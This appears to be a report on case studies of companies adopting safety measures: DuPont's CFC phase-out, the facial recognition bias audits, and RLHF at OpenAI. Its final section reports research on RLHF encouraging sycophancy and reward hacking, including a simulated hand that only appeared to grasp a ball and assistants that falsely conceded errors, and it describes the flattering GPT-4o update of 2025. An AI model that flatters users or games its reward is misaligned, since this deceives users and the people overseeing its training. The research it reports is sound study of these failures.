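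Over the hundred years that such models cover, emissions roughly triple if they grow 1.2% a year and rise almost twelvefold if they grow 2.5% a year. Haas cites projections in which the faster rate led to 90% more harm to public health. Steed and McFarland found that continued growth would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tried. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

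That September DuPont endorsed a worldwide limit. Joseph Glas, director of the Freon division, wrote in the company's statement that current emissions posed no immediate danger, but that scientists could not say what rate of growth would be safe. He did not mention the ozone hole, although Montague reported in an environmental newsletter that December that a company spokesman had given it as a reason for DuPont's position. Glas also wrote that substitutes lacked a market. Neither customers nor regulators had provided "the needed incentives", he said, and with such incentives the industry could introduce substitutes in about five years.

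Maxwell and Briscoe explain why DuPont might have wanted those incentives. CFCs had become a cheap bulk product, and large customers demanded discounts. Companies projected that the substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times as much. Fewer companies could compete to make them, because production required difficult chemistry and factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Customers could afford the higher price, since the coolant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, but they would not pay it while they could still buy CFCs. A legal limit on CFC production would lead them to switch, because manufacturers don't want to design new products around a coolant that may run short.

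Suppose a group of customers spends $150,000 a year on 100 tonnes of CFCs at $1.50 a kilogram, about the price at the time. If a limit on CFCs leads them to buy only 40 tonnes of a substitute at five times the price, they spend $300,000. Substitutes also cost more to make, but a team of experts working with the EPA in 1987 estimated that they cost only 3 to 5 times as much per kilogram as CFCs. The supplier can therefore sell less than half the tonnage and still make more profit. If customers find other ways to do without CFCs and buy only 15 tonnes of the substitute, they spend $112,500 and the supplier is probably worse off.

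DuPont also had reason to fear doing nothing. Steed and the director of the Alliance both believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first, and such rules would again not have bound European producers. The European companies suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough in substitutes. They eventually accepted the case for some limits, though Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended.

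On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs over about ten years. The EPA and environmental groups had wanted to end production within a decade, while DuPont had preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. DuPont supported the treaty as a compromise that was milder than the likely American law and would apply to its competitors.

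### Three weeks in 1988

Almost as soon as the countries signed, the evidence became much stronger. Research aircraft over Antarctica detected chlorine monoxide, the molecule in the last step of Molina and Rowland's chain, and this finding tied the hole to chlorine. On 22 February 1988 three senators, Robert Stafford, Max Baucus and Dave Durenberger, wrote to DuPont and challenged it to keep its promise from the 1970s.

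Heckert, by then chairman, replied on 4 March. He repeated the pledge but wrote that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists assembled by NASA, reported that ozone over much of the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7–3% since 1969, and by up to 6% in winter. This loss was measured over heavily populated areas, and it was larger than the models had predicted. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed advised Glas that CFC production would have to end almost completely, and senior managers accepted the advice in less than a week. DuPont's own analysis suggested that under the Montreal Protocol the rate of ozone destruction could still more than double over the next century.

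On 24 March the company told the senators it would phase out the chemicals. It gave no date, although it hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years. Its officials said the senators' letter had made no difference. But when they went to the Capitol to explain the new policy, they left out Stafford, who had instigated the letter.

A DuPont manager later testified that nobody had discussed the financial effect during that week. Glas told the family about the decision and said afterwards that "it felt good" (Abbotts, 1990, *Making of the Ozone Hole*). Maxwell and Briscoe report that the vice-president for external affairs argued that DuPont should announce before a rival got the credit. DuPont's competitors were not very surprised. A manager at ICI said it had been clear for some time that these CFCs would eventually disappear.

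### Scientists or profits

Haas argues that the scientists and their allies collected the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them form their policies. By persuading the United States and DuPont, they also changed the situation for every other government and company. DuPont's managers gave much the same account. It is believable because McFarland, a scientist employed by the company, sat on the expert panel and could tell the managers what its findings meant.

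But Haas's community is broad. A chart based on the study, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, includes Molina, Rowland and Farman, and two senior US State Department officials, John Negroponte and Richard Benedick. If American diplomats belong to the community, their success in the negotiations counts as its success, even where they won by threatening trade measures or stricter domestic laws. That makes it harder to tell how much the scientific evidence affected the outcome.

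Falkner doubts that the evidence settled the matter even in March 1988. The Ozone Trends Panel did not conclusively prove the link between CFCs and the ozone loss it measured, and it did not call for any particular policy. DuPont could have kept defending the Montreal limits as a reasonable precaution, as most of the industries that used CFCs did. Falkner argues that the company saw where the science was heading and acted early so that it could help governments plan an orderly phase-out.

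Maxwell and Briscoe think that DuPont had made its choice two years earlier, when it turned to substitutes, and that the panel's report only brought the date forward. They conclude that the treaty needed political pressure and scientific knowledge as well as economic incentives. Much of their evidence about motives comes from DuPont officials who volunteered to talk to them. These officials could describe the commercial advantages of a ban, but that does not show that those advantages decided the matter.

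DuPont officials denied to Maxwell and Briscoe that the company turned against CFCs because its patents were running out. The basic patents had expired in the 1940s, which supports their denial. Andersen and colleagues trace one form of the patent story to sceptics who claimed that the manufacturers had invented the ozone problem. The weaker claim that companies expected to profit from replacing CFCs is harder to dismiss. Mostafa Tolba, who led the United Nations Environment Programme during the negotiations, said that companies supported the treaty because it replaced unpatented chemicals with new, more profitable ones. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time the treaty was signed. These applications show that it expected to make money from the ban, though a company that had changed its position for purely scientific reasons would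 presumably have filed them too.

Critics also object to how DuPont handled its promise, whatever its motives. A company that promises to act on credible evidence, but decides for itself what is credible, can use the promise to delay regulation while it keeps selling. DuPont also changed what it said about substitutes as its strategy changed. While it opposed regulation, it said there were no effective substitutes, but once it favoured a treaty, it said it could develop them. Later, when asked why it was still making CFCs, it said substitutes were not ready for every use. In the critics' view, DuPont consistently put its shareholders first and adjusted its public reasons to fit their interests.

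One proposal is that DuPont should have published a standard of proof in advance and kept to it. That would have been more honest, but it might not have led to a much earlier decision. A standard written in 1975 would probably have used the global average ozone level, and in 1986 DuPont could still write that measurements showed no lasting change in that average over 20 years.

### How the case fares on the four tests

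The 1988 decision closely followed the panel's findings. The company refused on 4 March, the panel reported on 15 March and the company gave way on 24 March. It is hard to find a commercial event in those weeks that would explain the reversal, but managers also knew that the findings would lead governments to tighten the rules. The cause of the 1986 decision is harder to infer from its timing, because the internal review, the public alarm over the hole and the threat of American regulation all came within a few months.

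The cost of giving up CFCs was small for a company of DuPont's size. CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, or 2% of its revenue, and DuPont expected to replace much of that by selling more expensive products. It then spent more than $30 million on alternatives in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989.

DuPont's new business turned out worse than the company had hoped. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or to skip the cleaning. Congress taxed the windfall profits on the remaining CFCs and restricted hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes that do less damage to ozone. DuPont had planned to meet up to 40% of future demand with HCFCs. By 2017, according to Andersen and colleagues, fluorinated substitutes had taken over only about 15% of the uses of ozone-depleting chemicals. Falkner concludes that the industry never found a solution in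 which it lost nothing. But the managers' expectations in 1986 and 1988 are better evidence of their motives than the later results are. They seem to have expected a gain, so the phase-out is a poor example of a company accepting a loss for the sake of safety.

Every producer could read the same papers, but in 1986 DuPont moved while ICI and Atochem resisted. DuPont had atmospheric scientists on its staff who were close to the outside research, as Haas would expect of an early mover. It had also lost its spray-can business and faced a hostile regulator at home, as Maxwell and Briscoe would expect. Comparing the three companies therefore doesn't show which explanation mattered more. The German producer Hoechst made only about 0.5% of its turnover from CFCs and was already moving out of low-profit bulk chemicals. In December 1988, after a parliamentary commission had called for a 95% cut, it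 accepted an eventual phase-out, and in 1994 it became the first chemical company to stop production. This suggests that a company gives up a product more readily when it has little to lose, even if managers at all the companies believe the same science.

DuPont kept to its decision to stop making CFCs. In 1991, after new evidence that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, it brought its deadline forward to 1996, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) reported. It later planned to stop in 1994, until the US government asked it to continue for another year because car owners needed CFCs for their air conditioning. But by then a treaty bound its competitors and it had other products to sell, so keeping the promise no longer cost it much. It was less accommodating about HCFCs, which it told Congress were essential during the transition, and its lobbying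 helped secure later deadlines for them in the treaty.

Haas's explanation does not account for DuPont's slow response. If experts guided the company, it is hard to see why it helped found the Alliance in 1980, when the Academy was forecasting a 16% ozone loss, or why it wanted a transition of up to 30 years after its own scientists had warned about growth. Regulators also could not count on the experts to persuade other producers, since ICI and Atochem had access to the same evidence.

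Maxwell and Briscoe's profit-motive explanation also fits this early period poorly, but for a different reason. In 1980, CFCs were already earning little, DuPont had candidate substitutes, and the EPA was proposing restrictions that could have created a market for those substitutes, yet DuPont fought the proposal. The company may have objected because the rules would have applied only in the United States, or because the substitutes were not ready. A worldwide ban may also have been politically impossible until the ozone hole appeared, in which case the profit motive depended on a scientific discovery made outside DuPont.

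The letter of 4 March 1988 is hard to explain under either account. If DuPont had already decided that its future lay in substitutes, Heckert had little reason to defend CFCs to three senators and then face an embarrassing reversal within three weeks. But if the company was following the science, it is unclear why its chairman defended CFCs while its own scientist, McFarland, was on the panel that was about to contradict him. McFarland may have had to keep the findings confidential, or Heckert may have preferred to wait until they were public.

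## Audits of facial recognition systems since 2018

Research on facial recognition comes closer to an experiment than the ozone case did. In February 2018, two researchers reported in "Gender Shades" that software from three named companies made far more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with light-skinned men. That August, one of them retested the three companies and added two that the first study had not named. The named companies had improved a great deal, while the other two did about as badly as the named ones had at the start. Fixing the software was cheap. Deciding whether to sell it to the police was harder, and IBM, Amazon and Microsoft changed their positions only in June 2020.

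### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was building an art installation that used commercial software to track people's heads. Her team found that the software worked reliably only when a lighter-skinned member demonstrated it. According to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, Buolamwini, who is black, then tried photos of herself on several commercial programs. Some found no face, and the rest got her gender wrong.

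Companies could miss such failures because they tested on photographs of mostly lighter-skinned people. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined two standard test collections and found that lighter-skinned people made up 80% of one and 86% of the other. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the first, so a system could fail on most of them and still score well overall.

The two researchers built a more balanced collection of faces from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations were near opposite ends of the range of skin tones. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers classed the three lightest types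 as lighter and the other three as darker.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through three commercial services that label a face as male or female. They chose Microsoft and IBM for their market share, and Face++, made by the Chinese company Megvii, because earlier studies had found that Western and Asian systems each tend to work better on their own populations. The table gives the percentage of faces that each service mislabelled.

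| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Two of the services had error rates above 46% for women with the darkest skin type, hardly better than the 50% that tossing a coin would give.

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were of comparable quality and the members had the widest range of skin tones. Microsoft's service mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. They did not claim that skin colour alone caused the errors, because face shape or the way people present themselves as men or women might also have differed from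 the training data.

### The second test

Buolamwini and Gebru sent each company the results on 19 December 2017, with the other companies' names removed, and published them with the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its system 66 days after the notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested Amazon, which was selling its Rekognition software to police forces, and Kairos, a small company whose founder had responded publicly to the first study.

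| Service | Named in February 2018? | Darker women, 2017 (% wrong) | Darker women, 2018 (% wrong) | Everyone, 2018 (% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 | 4.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 | 6.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 | 8.7 |

The named companies' average error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 30% to about 7.5%. The two unnamed companies averaged 27% in 2018. If being named was the only relevant difference between the groups, it lowered the error rate by roughly 20 percentage points in a few months. This study is valuable because few studies of safety research have any comparison group.

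But five companies is a very small sample, and the researchers did not choose them at random. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so it is unclear whether they were already improving, or how fast. Both seem to have caught up somewhat soon afterwards. Kairos updated its system in October 2018, according to *Note to Press* (2019) by ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, and Amazon said it made significant improvements that November. Public naming may therefore have led the companies to make fixes several months earlier than they otherwise would have.

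Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson AI system, told MIT News in February 2018 that the company had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that it was not "specifically a response to" Buolamwini's paper. If so, the work began about half a year before IBM received the results. Puri did say that IBM had tested the model against the questions she raised, so the audit may have influenced how engineers checked the new model more than whether they built it.

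The case is stronger for Microsoft, which cited the study when it announced its update and described changes to its training data. Gebru had also joined Microsoft's research division by the time the paper came out, so one of the company's critics already worked there. Megvii, which improved the most, commented the least, at least in English. It did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment for a story that Insurance Journal ran as *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019).

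Buolamwini privately warned Amazon in June 2018 by sending it preliminary results, but she got no reply and found no improvement in the August test, according to SBS's *Amazon is pushing facial technology that a study says could be biased*. Amazon had only about two months to act before that test, while Microsoft had needed six, so the lack of improvement may not show that publicity matters more than information.

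The companies also had good commercial reasons to make this fix. It mostly required more varied training photographs, and every service that improved on darker-skinned women also became more accurate overall. IBM trained its new model on half a million images. Some of the burden fell on people outside the companies. IBM later released a collection of a million faces for studying diversity, taken from photographs on the photo-sharing site Flickr of people who had not agreed to that use.

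The named companies also knew what the test looked like. The researchers did not give them the portraits, but the paper explained how to assemble a similar set, and IBM did so. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only the answers in which its system was at least 99% confident. A company could have tuned its software to do well on parliamentary portraits without improving it much for passport queues or street cameras.

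Progress on labelling faces as male or female also did not guarantee progress on recognising individuals. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested how well 189 algorithms could tell whether two photos showed the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

### Amazon's objections

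Amazon disputed the second study the day after it came out. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran AI at the company's cloud business, made three main objections:

- The researchers had tested facial analysis, which labels features such as gender or a moustache. Police use facial recognition, which matches a face to a particular person and relies on different technology.
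- They had not reported a confidence threshold, the level of certainty below which a user discards an answer. Amazon recommended 99% for police work.
- They had used an outdated version. Amazon had run the new one on more than 12,000 images from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in how accurately it labelled gender.

Wood also complained that the researchers had not responded to Amazon's offers to work together.

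Buolamwini answered Amazon's objections in an essay summarised in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. She argued that some customers keep using old versions, that a system can be very confident and still wrong, and that police can use gender labels to narrow a search. She also said Amazon hadn't published enough about its test images for anyone to check them for bias. In March 2019, 26 researchers backed the study in an open letter, including a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud business and Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award. They pointed out that ethnic categories are a poor substitute for skin type, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*.

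Amazon was right that errors in labelling gender do not measure how often the police would match the wrong person, and ITIF made the same criticism. But NIST found racial disparities in matching too, which supported the researchers' broader worry. Amazon's point about confidence was weaker in practice, because a sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of only two police forces then known to use Rekognition, told reporters: "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." Discarding uncertain answers can also hide the problem. Buolamwini and Gebru had found that IBM's system was least confident with darker-skinned women, so a strict threshold would discard many of the faces that were hardest for it to classify.

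### Selling to the police

Making a facial recognition system more accurate does not settle whether the police should have it. In the June 2018 letter to Amazon, quoted by FedScoop, Buolamwini said that "completely flawless" software would leave just as much potential for abuse of marginalised groups. A company can respond to an audit of error rates by reducing the errors, which may even make its product easier to sell to police, but the campaigners wanted a change that would lose it customers.

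Amazon kept selling facial recognition to police for two years after critics asked it to stop. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) asked Congress to halt police adoption and listed civil rights groups, the Congressional Black Caucus, Amazon employees, shareholders and AI experts among the opponents so far. San Francisco had just banned its own agencies from using the technology. On the day of that testimony, only 2.4% of votes at Amazon's annual meeting supported a proposal to stop selling it to governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called for regulation but said that a ban on all government use would be "cruel in its humanitarian effect".

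A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020, and protests against racist policing spread across the United States and abroad. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition. VentureBeat's *IBM walked away from facial recognition. What about Amazon and Microsoft?* reported that more than 250 Microsoft employees urged their chief executive the next day to end contracts with police. On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition and said it hoped Congress would use the year to pass rules. On 11 June Microsoft promised not to sell facial recognition to American police departments until there was a national law on it.

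A *Fast Company* profile, *Joy Buolamwini*, credited its subject with getting Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, "to back down", although it also mentioned the protests over George Floyd's murder. The timing suggests the protests mattered more. Amazon had known about the audit results for two years and had publicly attacked them. It changed its policy about two weeks after the murder, and no new findings about the software appeared in that time.

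The protests explain less well why the companies gave up this particular product. They kept selling police other products, such as cloud storage and office software. But facial recognition already had a documented racial flaw, and an organised campaign was already demanding a moratorium. In *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*, the digital rights group Access Now credits both the audits and the years of pressure that followed them. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. The killing and the protests opened the window, and the researchers and campaigners had a proposal ready. Employees and shareholders had not moved Amazon on their own, but they made it likely that silence in June 2020 would cause trouble inside the companies as well as outside.

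The companies were also giving up very little money. Washington County's sheriff paid Amazon about $7 a month for its searches. PRNEWS's *Face, Off* relays a description of Amazon as "by far the biggest" seller of such technology to police, but that is hard to reconcile with its two known police customers, and Amazon published no figures. Microsoft said it was not selling facial recognition to American police departments, so its pledge gave up only possible future sales. IBM's service was the least accurate of the three originally named services in both tests. Each company could gain goodwill during intense public attention by leaving a market that brought in little revenue. The withdrawals are therefore a weak example of costly adoption.

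### The promises after 2020

Congress passed no facial recognition law during Amazon's one-year moratorium. In May 2021, shortly before the moratorium was due to expire, Amazon extended it indefinitely. Crockford and Takei of the American Civil Liberties Union welcomed the extension as a major milestone. The protests had faded by then, so the extension is better evidence of a lasting change than the first announcement. But the pledge is narrow. In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project that used Rekognition to search images for things such as weapons and nudity. Amazon replied that its moratorium covered only the comparison of faces in police investigations, and that nothing in the disclosure showed a violation.

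Microsoft went further than it had promised. In 2022 it announced that it would withdraw the features that guess a person's gender, age or emotions, including the gender classifier that Buolamwini and Gebru had tested and Microsoft had since improved. It also made customers apply for access to facial recognition. In 2024 it barred US police departments from using its cloud version of OpenAI's models for facial recognition.

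IBM's pledge has looked the weakest. In 2023 the company won a £54.7 million contract to build Britain's Home Office a biometric system that lets police and immigration officers search for people by fingerprint and photograph. IBM said this was neither general-purpose facial recognition nor mass surveillance. The contract is worth far more than anything IBM is known to have given up in 2020, and it suggests that the company interpreted its pledge loosely once substantial money was available.

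After the big companies withdrew, American police could still buy facial recognition from specialists such as NEC of Japan and Idemia of France, which had served them long before Amazon did. Clearview AI, a start-up that matches faces against billions of photos copied from the internet, already had hundreds of police customers at the time of the withdrawals. In 2023 its chief executive said that American police had run nearly a million searches with it. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security listed NEC as the supplier of Mobile Fortify, an app that lets immigration officers identify people by pointing a phone at them. It is unclear how much of this business would otherwise have gone to Amazon or Microsoft. Specialists have more to lose from a withdrawal than a company that sells facial recognition alongside hundreds of other products, and none of the main specialists joined the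 pledges of June 2020.

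## Training on human feedback, and the flattery it produced

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as safety research and became part of a commercial product when OpenAI used it to turn a program that predicts text into ChatGPT. Researchers later found that the method can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their welfare. They published their warnings in 2022 and 2023. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days.

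### Goals that are hard to write down

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher reward, a number that measures success. In a video game, the reward can be the score. But nobody can write a formula that measures exactly how well a robot has scrambled an egg, and a robot trained on a rough formula may earn a high reward while making a mess. Some safety researchers feared that much more capable systems would go wrong in the same way.

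*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described a way for people to teach a program a goal by comparing examples. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict those choices, and its predictions served as the reward in training. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. They calculated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, which made human judgement cheap enough to use in training.

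The learned reward could also teach the wrong behavior. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies never ended. In another of the project's experiments, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* cites the hand to argue that the method teaches a model to do whatever makes people press "approve", even if that means deceiving them.

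OpenAI then applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text but often ignored instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe four stages:

1. Contractors write good answers to sample requests, and engineers train the model to imitate them. This produces the starting model.
2. The model writes several answers to the same request, usually between four and nine, and a contractor ranks them.
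3. Engineers fit a reward model to the rankings. It takes a request and an answer and produces a single score.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and engineers adjust the language model towards higher scores. They subtract a penalty as its answers become less like those of the starting model.

To fit the reward model, engineers minimise a loss, a number that is larger when its predictions are worse. For each pair of answers,

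loss = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here r₁ is the score of the answer the contractor preferred, r₂ is the score of the other answer, and σ turns the gap between the scores into a probability. If answer A scores 1 and answer B scores 0, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. The loss is 0.31 if the contractor chooses A and 1.31 if the contractor chooses B. If people choose A 60% of the time over many such comparisons, the average loss is lowest when the gap is about 0.41, the natural logarithm of 60/40.

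Engineers train the language model to maximise its average reward minus λ × D. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from the starting model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to p × exp(r/λ), where p is the starting model's probability of giving that answer and r is its reward.

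Suppose the starting model gives answer A 20% of the time and answer B the other 80%. If A scores 0.41 higher than B, training with a penalty of λ = 1 raises A's share to 27%. With a weaker penalty, λ = 0.2, the same gap raises it to 65%. So training can turn a mild preference among raters into the model's usual behaviour. Engineers keep some penalty because the reward model has learned only from answers that contractors saw, and it may give high scores to strange ones they never saw.

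OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred a version the same size as GPT-3 to the original in 85% of comparisons. On tasks such as summarising a text, the InstructGPT models made things up about half as often as GPT-3.

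The training used less than 2% of the computing that had gone into GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues still worried about an "alignment tax", a loss of ability in other areas, and warned that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption". Early versions did worse on some standard tests of reading and translation, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training.

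In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for customers who built software on its models, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). This was the first time OpenAI had used its alignment research in a product. In November it launched ChatGPT, which it trained with the same methods and slightly different data. Engineers wanted the technique because it made the models easier to use and sell, so adopting it was easy and not costly.

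### Whether the method sped up the race

Some people who worry about AI risk think the main effect of this work was commercial. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, defended it in early 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers need to build the simple version of a safety method before they can study the harder ways it fails, and that more ambitious proposals use many of the same parts. He also thought others would have developed it anyway, because developers want models that do what people ask. If safety researchers had held it back, he argued, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more abrupt change.

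Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought that training on human feedback was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, had advanced AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. He also doubted that others would have built something similar soon, since the only other developer with its own version was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

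Christiano replied that OpenAI could have got nearly the same product by training a model to imitate good conversations. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because anyone could easily talk to it and because the public had not noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3, an improvement GPT-4 would soon have shown them anyway.

Some evidence came a few weeks later, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened users. Habryka took this to mean that a chatbot without training on human feedback was not commercially viable. But he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

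Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it had seemed. Habryka had meant $10 billion of the $200–500 billion that he thought the world would invest in AI in 2023, and Christiano accepted that as plausible. Christiano guessed that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, and he attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to training on human feedback. Neither could measure these effects. Habryka also worried that two very large and, he thought, less careful companies had joined the race, which an estimate in weeks doesn't capture.

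Christiano claimed that others would have developed the method anyway. If OpenAI's product engineers would have built it a year or two later, the safety researchers did little harm, but they also deserve less credit for improving the models. They may still have learned something useful by starting early, though Christiano conceded that they could have waited, because most of the more ambitious methods did not work well on the models of the time.

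### What researchers measured

Ouyang and colleagues had already noticed that InstructGPT tended to accept false assumptions. When they asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, its answer gave several theories. They had told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final tests. They also pointed out that a business customer might want a model that keeps users on its platform as long as possible, which those users might not want.

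In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, measured sycophancy directly in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They gave models short user biographies that expressed or implied certain views, each followed by a multiple-choice question from the user on the same subject. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), larger models repeated the user's preferred answer more often. On questions about philosophy and AI research, the largest models matched the user's view more than 90% of the time. They did so even before training on human feedback, and that training did not remove the tendency.

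A multiple-choice question after a biography is not much like ordinary use. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, therefore tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more realistic tasks:

- They asked for comments on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. The assistants were more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it.
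- They challenged answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- They suggested a wrong answer while saying they were really not sure. This reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with Meta's Llama 2 doing worst and OpenAI's GPT-4 best.
- They credited famous poems to the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

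The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. People also favoured truthful answers.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. When a user had a mistaken belief, the reward model scored a persuasive flattering answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the flattering answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so collecting more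 ratings of the same kind would probably not have solved the problem.

Anthropic's researchers were reporting a flaw in their own company's training, which makes the result more credible. Some kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 to score well on this reward model, but other kinds became less common in a separate test, where the researchers picked the answers the reward model scored highest. Sycophancy was also present before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

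Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) later showed in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training makes a model more sycophantic if answers that agree with a user's false belief are over-represented among the starting model's high-scoring answers. In the earlier numerical example, suppose raters compare an answer that agrees with a user's mistake with one that corrects it, and choose the first only 60% of the time. Training can still raise the model's rate of agreement from 20% to 65%. If the starting model agrees only 1% of the time, the same training raises the rate to about 7%, so it does less damage to a model that already corrects the mistake almost every time. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement in this way, and that the bias shifted behaviour in every set-up they tried.

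Developers also had cheap ways to reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues got better judgements from Anthropic's reward model by adding an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes training models on examples in which a claim's truth did not depend on the user's opinion. The models then repeated users' opinions up to 10% less often on questions without a correct answer.

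Researchers still disagree about how much to blame training on human feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that many tests confuse how strongly a user's claim pushes a model with how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. Later stages of training mostly change the firmness. The same paper cites a comparison of 17 models in which this later training increased sycophancy, while greater size and training in reasoning helped models resist it. Perez and colleagues found the opposite effect of size in 2022.

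### The update of April 2025

By the spring of 2025, OpenAI's engineers could read these warnings and copy published tests for sycophancy. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the model most of them used. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of what went wrong with it.

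The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI later concluded that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Clicks from users are also a riskier kind of feedback than contractors' rankings, because a ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs up may be the person the model has just flattered. In the experiments by Sharma and colleagues, the people judging the answers were not the ones who held the mistaken beliefs, and the researchers expected this to make the judgements more reliable.

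Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good. The new version also did well in an A/B test, in which the company gave it to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. Some of the company's expert testers said the new version felt slightly off, but they were thinking mainly of its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem.

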